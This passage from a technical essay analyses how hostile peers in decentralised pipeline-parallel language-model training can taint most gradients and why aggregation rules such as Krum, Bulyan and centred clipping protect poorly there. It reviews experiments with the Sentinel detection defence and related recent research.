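The differences between honest weight gradients are mostly noise, which aggregation is meant to remove, but the differences between honest activations are information that the next stage uses. Centred clipping would fail on activations for the same reason. A limit wide enough to leave honest activations unchanged would also let through a genuine activation from the wrong text, which Dolatabadi and colleagues found was enough to ruin training.

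Lu and colleagues similarly argue that activations vary more with the data than gradients do, so rules based on averages would hurt accuracy. They add that a robust rule would have to run at every exchange between stages, while a data-parallel system needs to run it only once per step.

Each activation gradient also belongs to a particular text. For example, suppose a stage multiplies its input by a weight, and two texts have inputs 1 and $-1$ and activation gradients 1 and $-1$, respectively. The weight gradient is the input times the activation gradient, which is 1 for both texts. If the replicas averaged their activation gradients first, they would get 0, and the weight would not change.

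### How a minority of peers can taint most gradients

Robust aggregation rules for weight gradients need most of the gradients they combine to be sound. In data-parallel training, a majority of honest workers is enough to ensure this. It may not be enough in a pipeline, because an honest replica computes a corrupted gradient whenever a malicious peer has handled the same micro-batch at another stage.

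The following is a back-of-the-envelope estimate, not a published result. Suppose outsiders can join $m$ stages, hostile peers do a fraction $\gamma$ of the work in each, and the system picks a peer at random every time. Suppose also that hostile peers always send false activations, which spoil the weight gradients of every stage. A micro-batch then avoids all of them with probability

$$(1-\gamma)^m .$$

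With 10% hostile peers in each of 8 stages, only 43% of the gradients that enter each average are clean. For most to be clean, the hostile fraction $\gamma$ in each stage has to stay below $1 - 2^{-1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of stages.

| Stages open to outsiders | Clean micro-batches with 10% hostile peers | Hostile share at which half are tainted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 12.9% |
| 8 | 43% | 8.3% |
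| 11 | 31% | 6.1% |
| 16 | 19% | 4.2% |

One of Pluralis-8B's five open stages had 12 contributors and 4 Pluralis machines. If all five had been like this, and the machines in each stage had shared the work equally, two hostile contributors per stage would have left 51% of micro-batches clean, and three would have left 35%.

*SENTINEL* assumes an honest majority in every stage, which is a much weaker condition. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate how many hostile peers a system can have if it assigns peers to stages at random and wants an honest majority everywhere with high probability. With 16 stages of 100 replicas each, their formula allows about 33% hostile peers at 95% confidence. But if a third of the peers in all 16 stages sent false activations, only about one micro-batch in 600 would be clean. (With 8 replicas per stage, as in most of their tests, the formula gives no guarantee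 at that confidence level even for a single hostile peer. It is a conservative bound, so honest majorities may still be likely.)

A fixed grid can be worse if the attackers occupy different rows. In a grid of 8 rows and 16 stages, four hostile peers in four different rows taint half of the contributions to every stage's average, although they are only 3% of the 128 peers. Three in different rows are enough to exceed the limit in Krum's proof. If all the hostile peers were in one row, they would taint only an eighth of the contributions.

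The estimate is also too optimistic in one respect, because replicas usually add up the gradients of several micro-batches before averaging with each other. With 2% hostile peers in each of 8 stages, 85% of micro-batches are clean. But if a replica in the trusted last stage adds up ten of them, its total is clean only 20% of the time. A single very large false gradient can dominate that total, so most replicas in the last stage could submit bad gradients even though they are all honest. Clipping each micro-batch's gradient before adding it would reduce this problem.

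Smaller false gradients can give all replicas nearly the same wrong average. Suppose clean micro-batches give a gradient of 1, tainted ones give $-1$, and 57% of micro-batches are tainted. Over many micro-batches, each of the eight replicas in the last stage gets an average of about $-0.14$. Because these averages agree closely, a robust rule would accept a gradient with the wrong sign.

Random routing also weakens defences that rely on history. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same workers are hostile throughout. If a different group can be hostile in each round, their lower bound shows that no algorithm can reach the optimum. They suggest registering participants to prevent this, but registration doesn't help if honest, registered peers send tainted gradients because they were upstream or downstream of an attacker. The averaging rule then receives bad gradients from different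 replicas at every step.

Several of the assumptions can fail in the operator's favour. Hostile peers who tamper with only one micro-batch in ten taint far fewer gradients. False activation gradients affect only the stages upstream, so with 10% hostile peers a stage loses its clean majority only if seven or more open stages come after it. The median can also stay among the clean values when most contributions are tainted. If 57% of the contributions are huge random numbers, about half of them positive and half negative, they roughly cancel out in the ranking. To control the median, the attackers have to shift their values in a consistent direction.

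The assumption that every peer gets an equal share of the work is likely to fail in the attackers' favour, because SWARM and Agora send more work to faster peers. If the hostile 10% of peers were twice as fast as the rest, they would get 18% of the work, and only 20% of micro-batches would pass through 8 stages without reaching a hostile peer.

An operator could make activations comparable by giving the same micro-batch to three replicas of each stage and taking the median of their outputs. Two honest replicas would then outvote a single hostile one. If 10% of peers were hostile, at least two of the three replicas would be hostile 2.8% of the time, and about 80% of micro-batches would pass through 8 stages safely, compared with 43% with one peer per stage. But the pipeline would do three times as much computing for the same amount of training, whereas Lu and colleagues' duplicate layers only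 double it.

### Sentinel with a plain average, Krum and Bulyan

In one experiment, Dolatabadi and colleagues came close to comparing replicas' activations with one another. They turned off Sentinel's memory, so it compared each message with the stage's average at a single step instead of a running average. The hostile peers sent old activations. Sentinel caught all of these peers, but it also flagged ten honest peers for every three hostile ones, a precision of 23%. Banning everyone in the attacked stages would have been about as precise, because at least a quarter of the peers there were hostile.

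The loss ended at 6.25, compared with 3.83 for the normal version of Sentinel, which made no mistakes in this test. The bans themselves may have caused some of the damage. Even a short running average solved most of the problem. With a decay rate of 0.6, the last two steps made up 64% of the average, precision rose to 95%, and the loss fell to 3.89.

A likely explanation is that an average over a few unrelated texts is little help in predicting the next text's activation. The average also includes the hostile messages. A median would have limited their influence, but it would still have summarized unrelated texts. The experiment didn't test this, and it used the average only to decide whom to ban, not to replace anyone's activations.

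In another experiment, Dolatabadi and colleagues kept Sentinel running but replaced the plain average of weight gradients with Krum or Bulyan, a later rule of the same general kind. They trained the model on FineWeb under the same mixed attack as before, with three of the eight peers hostile in each attacked stage.

| Set-up | Precision | Hostile peers caught | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 3.840 |
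| Sentinel alone | 81.8% | 92.3% | 3.827 |
| Sentinel and Krum | 93.6% | 80.6% | 3.873 |
| Sentinel and Bulyan | 85.3% | 80.6% | 3.883 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the robust rules have no significant effect on convergence and that the two kinds of defence complement each other, but the loss was about 0.05 higher with the rules than without them. The difference could come from discarding honest gradients, since Krum uses only one replica's gradient out of eight, or from attackers that Sentinel missed. The runs with and without the rules were also not quite the same experiment, because the detection rates can't all be based on the same number of hostile peers.

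The results suggest that an operator can add Krum or Bulyan to Sentinel with little downside, but they don't show that either rule protects a pipeline. No peer in the experiment lied about its weight gradient, which is the attack the rules were designed to stop, and the published comparison doesn't include Krum or Bulyan without Sentinel. Krum's proof also doesn't cover stages where three of eight peers are hostile, as they were here.

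### Recent work

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a robust aggregation rule for pipeline activations. Sentinel comes closest. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that it resembles centred clipping, which also compares new values with past ones, but Sentinel uses the comparison to exclude peers and never merges their activations.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that the data-parallel rule MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum, which practitioners often prefer to Krum, averages several of the best-scoring vectors instead of keeping only one. The proof could matter for the all-reduce within a stage, where discarding seven gradients out of eight is wasteful. Pipeline research has concentrated on other problems. *Go With The Flow* (2025), which deals with machines that leave mid-run, notes that few papers had considered decentralised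 training of large language models, and that earlier decentralised work had mostly used data parallelism.
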